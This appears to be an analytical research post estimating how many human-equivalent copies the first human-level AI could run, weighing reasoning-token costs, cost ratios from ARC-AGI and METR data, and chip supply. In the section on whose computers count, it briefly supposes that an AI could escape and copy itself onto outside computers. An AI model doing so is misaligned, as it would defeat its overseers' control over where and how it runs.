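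By the middle of the year, the authors thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still used the computing inputs from December, although one author now expected more spending on AI than those inputs assumed. The update also added the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms, which somewhat slows the predicted progress after automation.

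Slower progress would most affect the count for the end of 2027, which assumes the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion in a few months. If it stayed at 10 trillion, Dean's million H100-equivalents could run about 360,000 copies at 360 tokens a second, with 4-bit arithmetic and 65% utilisation. That is well below the 600,000 in his table.

A later date for human-level AI doesn't reduce the number of copies, because the leading company will have more chips by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies that its computing capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year. If a company growing at that rate reached Dean's first milestone a year late, with a model of the same size running on the same 6% share of its chips, it could run 750,000 copies instead of 300,000.

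## How does long reasoning on each task lower the count?

A copy that writes 230 tokens a second, as in AI 2027's table for early 2027, produces about 830,000 tokens an hour. If it needs that many tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, it works at human pace. If it needs a hundred times as many, the job takes 100 hours, and a hundred such copies do the work of one person working around the clock.

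The first human-level AI might reach human level only when it reasons at great length. Most published estimates of the number of copies leave out this possibility, which became hard to ignore in 2024 with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

### Three ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way for a model to reason longer is to write a longer chain of thought, in which it writes out its steps, checks them and backtracks before it answers. A cluster that processes 100 million tokens a second can finish 100 tasks a second if each takes 1 million tokens, but only 10 if each takes 10 million.

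The loss can be larger than that, because a longer chain also takes up more memory. In AI 2027's memory calculation, making contexts ten times as long cut the chips' total output to less than a sixth of what it had been. A chain ten times as long could therefore take more than sixty times as much chip time. Developers can avoid part of this loss by having the model summarise its earlier work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) whenever a model's context passed 130,000 tokens.

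A second way is to make many attempts and pick the best. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 44, but 44 attempts use 44 times as many tokens as one. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, over four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase also cuts the number of problems a cluster can work on at once by a factor of ten.

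The formula counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. People can run tests to find a working program, but they can't check a business plan that way. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmitting raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't.

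The third way is a team of agents, in which one might plan the work, several carry it out and others check it. The team counts as the number of people who would be needed to do the same work, so ten agents that debate a job one person could do count as one worker.

Running many copies is already a form of test-time reasoning, but this doesn't undermine the argument, because a developer has to choose between having a million copies do a million jobs and having them work in groups of a hundred on 10,000 harder jobs. An estimate that counts a million workers and also credits them with the groups' better answers is too high.

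### Ord's hundredfold cut

Ord starts from Amodei's estimate of millions of copies. A model can gain abilities from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, or from using more inference on each task. If a model gains its abilities by using 100 times as much inference per task, the company can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once as an equally capable model that gained them from pre-training.

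Alternatively, Ord says in a footnote, the number of copies stays the same and each becomes a hundred times slower. Amodei's copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so they would slow to between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Either way, a million copies would do the work of 100,000 to 1 million people instead of 10 million to 100 million. Slower copies better describe long chains of thought, whereas making many attempts in parallel reduces the number of copies but not their speed.

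But the equally capable model in this comparison would probably be larger, so it would need more computation per token. Ord's 1% doesn't account for that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that even after allowing for the larger model's extra computation, replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with reasoning makes every use about ten times as expensive. If transformative AI needed 10,000 times GPT-4's pre-training compute and developers used longer reasoning instead, a system that would have cost $1 an hour might cost $10,000 an hour.

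### How much training can reasoning replace?

Ord relies on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. He summarizes it as finding that ten times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI later repeated the study's rule of thumb that any one technique can save roughly a factor of ten.

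An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a single exchange rate, at which a tenfold increase in inference replaces a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training takes 27 times more inference. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the pre-training has 3.2 times as many parameters. Dividing 27 by 3.2 gives 8.5, which is close to the tenfold increase in cost that Ord gave in the interview.

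A newer measurement gives a similar answer. In the August 2026 analysis published by MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these figures differ by only 14-fold, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The comparison is also rough because the models differ in age and training methods.

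Reasoning looks even more efficient when compared with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes Ord's comparison of the two, which used OpenAI's charts for o1. On a maths competition, a hundred times more reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching a hundred times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts the exact figure, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training algorithms may have improved the returns from reinforcement learning since. But it agrees that reasoning is often the more efficient way to solve a task that a model can solve at all.

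That condition excludes some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than usual and measured how much their scores rose. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 12 percentage points on average, though the test had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. If a model falls short of human level on a task like that, this kind of reasoning can't make up the difference, so the number of human-level workers for that task is zero.

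MIRI found that newer models can usually make use of more tokens before their scores level off. Forethought cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model on a set of visual puzzles without reaching a plateau, although this compares different models. But MIRI found a plateau in every period, and models with more training compute still scored higher at any given number of tokens.

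### Why the count can fall twice

Long reasoning increases the number of tokens per task. If it also replaces some training compute, human-level AI can arrive after a smaller training run, which implies a smaller cluster.

Suppose reasoning lets a developer reach human level with a hundredth of the training compute, but the model needs 100 times more tokens per task. If the training run takes the same length of time, the cluster needs only a hundredth of the computing power. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so the model also has a tenth as many parameters and each token takes a tenth as much computation.

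A cluster with a hundredth of the power, running a model that uses a tenth as much computation per token, processes a tenth as many tokens a second. Each task takes 100 times as many tokens, so the cluster does the work of a thousandth as many people.

If the developer has the larger cluster anyway, the result is very different. The smaller model then lets it process ten times as many tokens a second as the larger model would have. Each task takes 100 times as many, so the cluster does the work of only 10 times fewer people. If training compute falls by a factor of *a* and tokens per task rise by a factor of *r*, the general formulas are:

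**reduction on the cluster that trained the model = r × √a**

**reduction on a cluster of fixed size = r ÷ √a**

For example, the training run projected for 2030 uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and its cluster can then do the work of 28 million people at 10 tokens a second each. If the model instead takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train but must generate 1,000 tokens a second to do one person's work, the smaller cluster that trained it can do the work of 28,000 people. The 2030 cluster, running this smaller model at the same 1,000 tokens a second per person, can do the work of 2.8 million.

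The thousandfold and tenfold reductions mostly apply to different dates. In the Epoch AI projection behind that example, the largest training runs grow about 50-fold between 2027 and 2030, so a run 100 times smaller would come more than three years earlier. The thousandfold figure compares an early human-level AI on the chips of its day with a later one on later chips, while the tenfold figure compares two models on the same chips. A company that owns far more chips than it used for training will be closer to the tenfold case.

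An even trade of 100 for 100 is also the most favourable rate in the range Ord reports. The table shows the effect of the other rates when training compute falls by a factor of 100.

| Exchange rate | Tokens per task rise by | Reduction on the training cluster | Reduction on a fixed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold inference replaces tenfold training | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| MIRI, from its token counts | 210 | 2,100 | 21 |
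| MIRI, as stated | 630 | 6,300 | 63 |
| Forethought's 0.7 | 720 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Tenfold inference replaces about threefold training | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is probably out of reach for most tasks, because a model would have to keep improving over a 10,000-fold increase in tokens.

The assumption that model size grows with the square root of training compute can also fail. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, according to MIRI's analysis, but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. Choosing the smaller model would therefore save much less computation per token than the factor of three that the Chinchilla rule implies. A developer might also save training compute by stopping early. In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), a team from Huawei and the University of Waterloo combined partly trained models with extra test-time compute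 and matched fully trained ones with up to 92% less training compute. But stopping early doesn't make the model smaller, so the extra tokens lower the number of copies a fixed cluster can run.

Developers who expect a model to use a lot of computation on each task may choose to train a smaller one, and a given cluster could then run more copies. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates which model a developer should train if the model will make many attempts at each problem. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Under the paper's formulas, which were fitted to 106 small models, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. However, the largest model in the experiment had under a billion parameters,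 the tasks were simple, and the scores counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson predicted that the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one. He wrote in a footnote to his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy that a developer will first be able to perform all cognitive tasks by using a huge amount of computation on each, so each AI worker will take a lot of compute to run. His argument about the 3 trillion copies depends on the same reasoning.

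### Greenblatt's 20,000

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the size of this effect at the end of 2024, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He worked in dollars, so he didn't have to guess the model's size or the number of tokens it needs.

He started with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. He assumed this spending would triple every year, because total compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and better hardware accounted for about 1.5-fold of that. After three years, the company would be spending 27 times as much, or about $15 million an hour.

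He then assumed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match such experts costs ten times as much for the same work, or $3,000. The company's $15 million therefore buys the work of 5,000 experts at any moment. Multiplying by 4 for the longer hours that AI can work gives his total:

**$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents**

Greenblatt calls this a low-effort calculation, and the tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption. The table changes one input at a time.

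| Change | Human equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 |
| Spending grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 10,000 |
| Spending grows 3.4-fold a year | 30,000 |
| Half the compute goes to experiments and training | 10,000 |
| Experts cost $100 an hour, and AI still costs ten times as much | 60,000 |
| Experts cost $100 an hour, and AI still costs $3,000 | 20,000 |
| AI works the same hours as people | 5,000 |
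| AI costs 100 times as much as an expert | 2,000 |
| AI costs the same as an expert | 200,000 |
| AI costs a hundredth as much | 20 million |

The human wage affects the result only because Greenblatt states the AI's cost as a multiple of it. Across the growth rates he considered, the result varies by a factor of about three, whereas the AI's cost could plausibly vary by a factor of thousands. The same $15 million an hour would supply Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers only if an hour of expert work cost 60 cents.

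The 20,000 needs no further division by a reasoning multiplier, since the AI's reasoning is part of what makes it cost $3,000.

A company in this position might also choose not to run 20,000 experts, because, as Greenblatt noted, it could be better to spend less on each task and complete more of them. One commenter imagined AI that matches top experts at ten times their cost, alongside weaker AI that does skilled work at a hundredth of the cost. The choice would depend on whether a project gains more from a few excellent workers or many moderately good ones. Greenblatt thought the shortage of expert-level AI might last three months or less.

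### Longer tasks also take more tokens

AI systems now use far more tokens per task than they did in 2024. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Greenblatt separates two causes. AI systems have taken on tasks that would take a person longer, and they may also be using more computation for the same amount of human work. Only the second lowers the number of human equivalents a cluster can run. If a job that takes a person ten hours needs ten times as many tokens as a one-hour job, the cluster finishes a tenth as many of the longer jobs but does the same amount of human work.

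He expects the number of tokens to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to a point, and much faster beyond it. He suggests that in some fields, eight times as much compute might let a model complete tasks only twice as long. The same cluster would then do the work of a quarter as many people. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could handle longer tasks at a similar share of the human cost.

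Britain's AI Security Institute tested the first part of this on 289 software and security tasks. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose about in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or slightly more slowly. A footnote puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week of work at billions. Those examples don't fit the finding, because a 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes and a proportional rise would put a week of work in the tens of millions of tokens at most. If the billions are right, each minute of human work takes about 400 times as many tokens in a week-long job as in a one-minute job, and the number of workers would be about 400 times lower for the longer job.

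AISI's other results lie between these extremes, though much closer to a proportional rise. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. On shorter security tasks, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. The limit rose 20-fold and the task length 7-fold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled.

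### Easy tasks, and reasoning done in advance

A human-level AI wouldn't need to reason at length about everything. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard maths problem and nothing extra on an easy question. If people spend 1% of their working time on problems that need 1,000 times the usual tokens, and the rest on work that needs no extra reasoning, average token use rises only 11-fold and the number of human equivalents falls by the same factor. The hard problems then take up more than 90% of the computing power. A laboratory that wants AI only for its hardest research problems would still see close to the full thousandfold reduction.

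Developers can also do the long reasoning once, during training. Forethought describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program chose its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search would pick. The improved model played better without searching, and better still when it searched again. In a similar process called distillation, a language model can learn from long chains of reasoning to reach the same answers in fewer steps, or a smaller model can learn to imitate those chains.

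Distillation reverses both parts of the double effect. Each task takes fewer tokens, and the computation used to produce the reasoning adds to the training run without making the model larger. If this extra computation doubles the computing power needed to finish training on time, the cluster can run twice as many copies afterwards. In a simple example from Epoch AI, a company can double its output either by running twice as many copies or by doubling its training compute so that each piece of work takes less inference.

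There is some evidence that newer models can reach the same result with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

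McFadyen and colleagues found less consistent savings when they compared successive models on tasks that each could solve. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. They improved more clearly by solving problems that older models couldn't. Developers can reduce the computation needed for older abilities while the newest ones still require a lot, and the first human-level AI will by definition depend on the newest ones. Its developer must also generate long chains of reasoning before training a more efficient model on them.

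## Does AI need more money than a person to do the same work?

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 showed how expensive long reasoning could become. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI, gave the model ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. With 6 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% of a private set of 100. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% but used 57 million tokens per puzzle, about 170 times as many as with 6 attempts, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

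At first, ARC Prize gave a price only for o3's cheaper setting, $6,677 for a public set of 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The other setting used about 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) noticed in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that these figures are enough to estimate the missing price, which comes to about $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 at that setting seemed to cost nearly 600 times as much as a person.

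ARC Prize then changed its estimate twice. In March 2025 it raised the estimate from about $3,000 a puzzle to perhaps $30,000, because it had decided that o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide to the price (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*). In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, which gives $4,560 a puzzle. All three figures are for the same run and differ only in the assumed price of a million tokens, which went from about $60 to about $600 and then to $80.

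ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* shows that by the end of July 2026, a Chinese model could score 89.0% on the private puzzles for 2 cents each. That is 1/250 of what ARC Prize paid people, and less than 1/200,000 of o3's final price. The drop from o3's price is so large partly because o3 needed 1,024 attempts for its best score. The newer model also scores higher than o3's cheaper setting, which cost $26 a puzzle at the final price, or 1,300 times as much. Developers have also had time to train models on puzzles like these, so the price of other work has probably fallen less.

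### From a bill to a number of workers

The cost ratio is the cost of having an AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do the same task. It was about 900 for o3's best score on the puzzles and 0.004 for DeepSeek's model.

It can stand in for the reasoning multiplier, which nobody can measure for an AI that doesn't exist yet, because the bill for a finished task already includes the tokens spent on reasoning. Greenblatt's calculation used it in this way, and the general formula is:

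**human equivalents at work at once = compute spending per hour ÷ (human wage per hour × cost ratio)**

Suppose a company spends $1 million an hour on AI to do the work of engineers who cost $120 an hour. If the AI costs as much as the engineers for the same work, the company gets the work of 8,300 engineers at any moment. If the AI costs 10 times as much, as Greenblatt assumed for the first AI to match top experts, the company gets the work of 830. If it costs 3% as much, the company gets the work of 280,000. As before, each of these totals would fill about four times as many full-time jobs.

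### How Ord measured the hourly cost

METR summarises what a model can do by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially since GPT-2, which could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds.

Ord reports in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that over the same seven years, the leading models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens generated per task. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the AI still costs the same multiple of a human wage. If the cost grows faster than that, the newest models become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

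Ord asked METR what its tests had cost, but the totals weren't much use. METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach, so it keeps spending after the model has stopped improving, sometimes many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against its budget per task.

He calculated the hourly cost at a point on such a curve by dividing the money by the horizon. For example, a model that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour. Each model's curve has a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, more money still buys a longer horizon, but with diminishing returns. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

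At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, which gives cost ratios of 0.003 to 0.33. The models cost far more on tasks closer to the longest they could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate.

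Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would partly reflect spending that can't continue, and people would have to wait for prices to fall before using each new ability.

He acknowledged that he had little data. The chart covered only a few models, and some of their curves jumped at the end because the models didn't submit their answers until the budget ran out. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and more expensive model, so both may have been several times cheaper than estimated. In a later chart that measured tokens instead of dollars, the correlation remained, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller. In *The Scaling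 Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told a reader that his result was only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

### The reply, task by task

A 2026 reply on LessWrong used METR's records of individual tasks to reach the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens by the model's price per token, then divided that by the human cost of the same task.

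The first test covered successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as each model's own horizon. The median cost ratio for recent leading models was about 3%. It had not risen from one generation to the next, even though horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't have higher cost ratios than shorter ones, and if anything the ratios fell. This doesn't prove that models become more efficient on long tasks, because they fail at most of them, and the ones they finish are probably the ones that happened to be cheap.

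For the third test, the author counted a run as a failure if it cost more than a set fraction of the human cost. Tight limits ruled out some models and shortened the horizons of others, but the horizon still doubled about every three months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost or only 1/32.

The token prices are rough. METR's data doesn't separate the tokens a model read from those it wrote, so the author averaged the two prices. This could overstate the cost, because agents mostly reread their own records, and those tokens are cheap. The author checked the method against a few tasks with known costs and found it reasonable.

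### Why the two analyses disagree

The two methods give very different costs for GPT-5. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task would cost $240. In the reply's data, the median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks was $1.29.

Part of this gap comes from pricing GPT-5's tokens as if they were o1's. Most of the rest comes from dividing a per-task budget by a horizon. Suppose a model always costs $1 for each hour a task would take a person, so a two-hour task costs $2 and an eight-hour task costs $8. It completes half of all two-hour tasks and a few eight-hour ones. METR calculates the horizon from tasks of every length, so the eight-hour successes lengthen it. The model therefore needs a budget of $8 per task to reach its full horizon of two hours. Ord's method divides $8 by two hours and gets $4 an hour, although no task the model completed cost more than $1 per hour of human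 work.

The reply estimates that the method overstates the typical hourly cost of a success by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. An error that varies so much between models can also create or hide a trend.

But customers also pay for failed runs. If the model in this example uses up its whole $8 budget whenever it fails, a customer will on average pay for one failure and one success to get each two-hour task done. That comes to $10, or $5 an hour, which is closer to Ord's figure than to the reply's. This estimate depends on whether failed runs use up their budgets. With failures included, the reply's median ratio barely moved for most models but rose for o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they never finished. The median also isn't the best measure here, because a few very expensive failures can add a lot to a company's total bill without changing the median.

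So the data support the reply on the main point. On software tasks that models could finish about half the time, AI cost far less than people, and there is no good evidence that this was changing. We can't infer from the data what a human-level AI will cost, because it would have to succeed at nearly everything, including tasks well beyond the horizons of the models in the data. The reply's author accepts that the first AIs with human-level intelligence may cost more than people.

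METR has also proposed a measure that compares how much an AI and a person each have to spend, including on experiments, to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two cost the same. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it, so the same model can have a cost ratio below 1 on a small project and above 1 on a large one.

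### Small tasks and large projects

On small tasks, a leading model can cost more than a person. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests. That works out to about $35 an hour, which can't be compared directly with a wage because the 45 minutes are the model's time, not a person's. The same $26.54 would pay a $120-an-hour engineer for about 13 minutes. At that average cost, Fable 5.2 is cheaper on any task that would take the engineer longer than that.

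Many tasks are worth less than that. SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, where it expects the best models to be most valuable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that SemiAnalysis left out fields such as government and property because many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

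On a large project, AI can cost more and still be cheaper than human labor, but people also need to supervise the work. In a hypothetical example, a team of five engineers at $120 an hour would need a year to rewrite a large program, at a cost of about $1.2 million. If one engineer finishes the job in three months with $100,000 worth of AI, the AI costs about 8% as much as the team. The engineer's time adds about $60,000, which raises the total to 13%.

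The table shows how much human work an AI budget of $1 million an hour would buy at some of these ratios, assuming a wage of $120 an hour.

| Work and source of the ratio | Cost ratio | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3 with 1,024 attempts | 900 | 9 |
| Greenblatt's assumption for top experts | 10 | 830 |
| METR's tasks, o3 at its full horizon, from Ord | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| METR's tasks, GPT-5 at two hours, from Ord | 1 | 8,300 |
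| METR's tasks, successful runs in the reply | 0.03 | 280,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.004 | 2.1 million |

Each row's ratio applies only to the kind of work it was calculated for, so a company couldn't use the last row to estimate how many lawyers it could replace with AI.

### What the bills leave out

Most of these ratios use the prices companies charge customers, but a company that runs its own model pays only for the computing. If the price is twice the cost of the computing, the company's cost ratio is half as high, and it can run twice as many human equivalents for the same money. The spending and the cost ratio therefore have to be measured the same way, either both at customer prices or both at computing cost.

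Prices also change for reasons that have little to do with computing. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than for the previous version. Customers can't tell how much of a price cut comes from cheaper computing rather than competition. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which doubles the cost ratio for the same work. Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to computing costs, because anyone can run the models and competition keeps prices closer to cost.

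The formula could instead overestimate the number of workers if a company sold its model for less than the computing cost. A commenter on Epoch AI's study of falling prices pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so customers may pay less than the full cost.

Failures and checking also cost money. If half of all attempts fail, and failures cost as much as successes, a ratio of 3% per attempt becomes 6% per finished task. The $1 million an hour then buys the work of 140,000 people instead of 280,000. If a person also had to spend 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of finished work, checking it all would take 35,000 people, whose wages would be about four times the AI bill. A human-level AI could do the checking itself, but that would take more computing power.

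AI does much worse on work where success is a matter of judgment than on software and puzzles. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR on several kinds of work related to AI research. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't yet measure a cost ratio for work like this, because AI can't do it at any price anyone has tried.

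### New abilities start out expensive

The first AI to reach a new level usually costs much more than later AIs that match it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

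In its earlier answer to Ord, Epoch AI had used a lower estimate, that the cost of the same abilities falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Ord's data couldn't show this rate because every model he studied was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI gave the example of an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complicated economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell 10-fold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

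A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, because finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to sign off on the result. This seems right for current systems. The difference would matter less for an AI that could handle those steps itself, because their cost would then fall too.

The price started high again on ARC Prize's newer puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, in a test that cost $26,000. By then, a model could solve most of the older ARC-AGI-1 for 2 cents a puzzle.

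If the first human-level AI costs ten times as much as a person, its price would fall to the human level in 6 to 18 months at the rates Roodman and Bye found. At their average rate, the company spending $1 million an hour would go from 830 human equivalents to about 11,000 in a year without spending more. Roodman and Bye suggest that some of the early price may be a premium the seller can charge until competitors catch up. The developer doesn't pay that premium on its own copies, so it could run more of them from the start than the price implies.

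The ratio at the start also depends on how much someone is willing to pay. METR's tests recorded what the models' work happened to cost, and a company that wants human-level AI before its rivals can spend far more per task than the 3% in the reply. Spending more could make human-level AI arrive sooner, but the same budget would then run fewer workers when it arrives.

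## How many copies would the compute of 2026 run?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the start of 2026, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and the whole world had about 16 million in operation. The world's chips could therefore run about nine times as many copies of the same model as OpenAI's could. Davidson and Amodei counted only the cluster that trained the model, which is just part of one company's chips.

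### Whose computers count

The training cluster is the only set of computers that the developer of a human-level AI is certain to have. As the BlueDot study argued, competition from rivals or a government's security rules could keep the developer from getting more.

Byrnes, who objected that the developer could earn money from rented chips and outbid everyone else for more, thinks the training cluster is usually the wrong thing to count. Someone could also steal the AI, rivals could build their own, or it could escape and copy itself. He would divide all the world's computing power, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s per AI. By that method, the 16 million H100-equivalents alone could run about 320 million AIs at their rated 8-bit speed, though he doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model.

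The bidding argument works only if the AI's work on each extra chip sells for more than the chip's rent. If the first human-level AI costs ten times as much as a person, as Greenblatt assumed, its developer would lose money by renting chips to do ordinary jobs.

Getting more computers would also take time. One reply to Byrnes was that customers must choose to hand over their work before the developer has any extra income, and that cloud providers have already promised much of their capacity to others. Meta's contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, for example, runs until the end of 2031, according to Epoch AI. Byrnes accepts that the developer might have only its own computers for a while. Defenders of the narrower count think that period could be long.

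Events in 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal includes part of a second data centre and costs up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices. So a company with a popular AI can outbid others for chips, including chips that a rival was using, well before its AI reaches human level.

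But Anthropic needed months to do it. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though some of that increase went to higher prices rather than more chips. Money probably didn't hold it back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a case study, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on a leading lab's growth.

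Security requirements can restrict a model's use even on its developer's own chips. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and began to require higher-security research environments for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company that takes these precautions on its own computers would be unlikely to run a more dangerous model on outsiders' computers.

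Some of the world's chips are also poorly suited to large models. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions and measured how many agents each system could serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips served far more agents than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and full racks did better than single servers. An old chip in a small server therefore adds fewer copies than you would expect from its FLOP/s. Having chips from several makers is less of a problem, since Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

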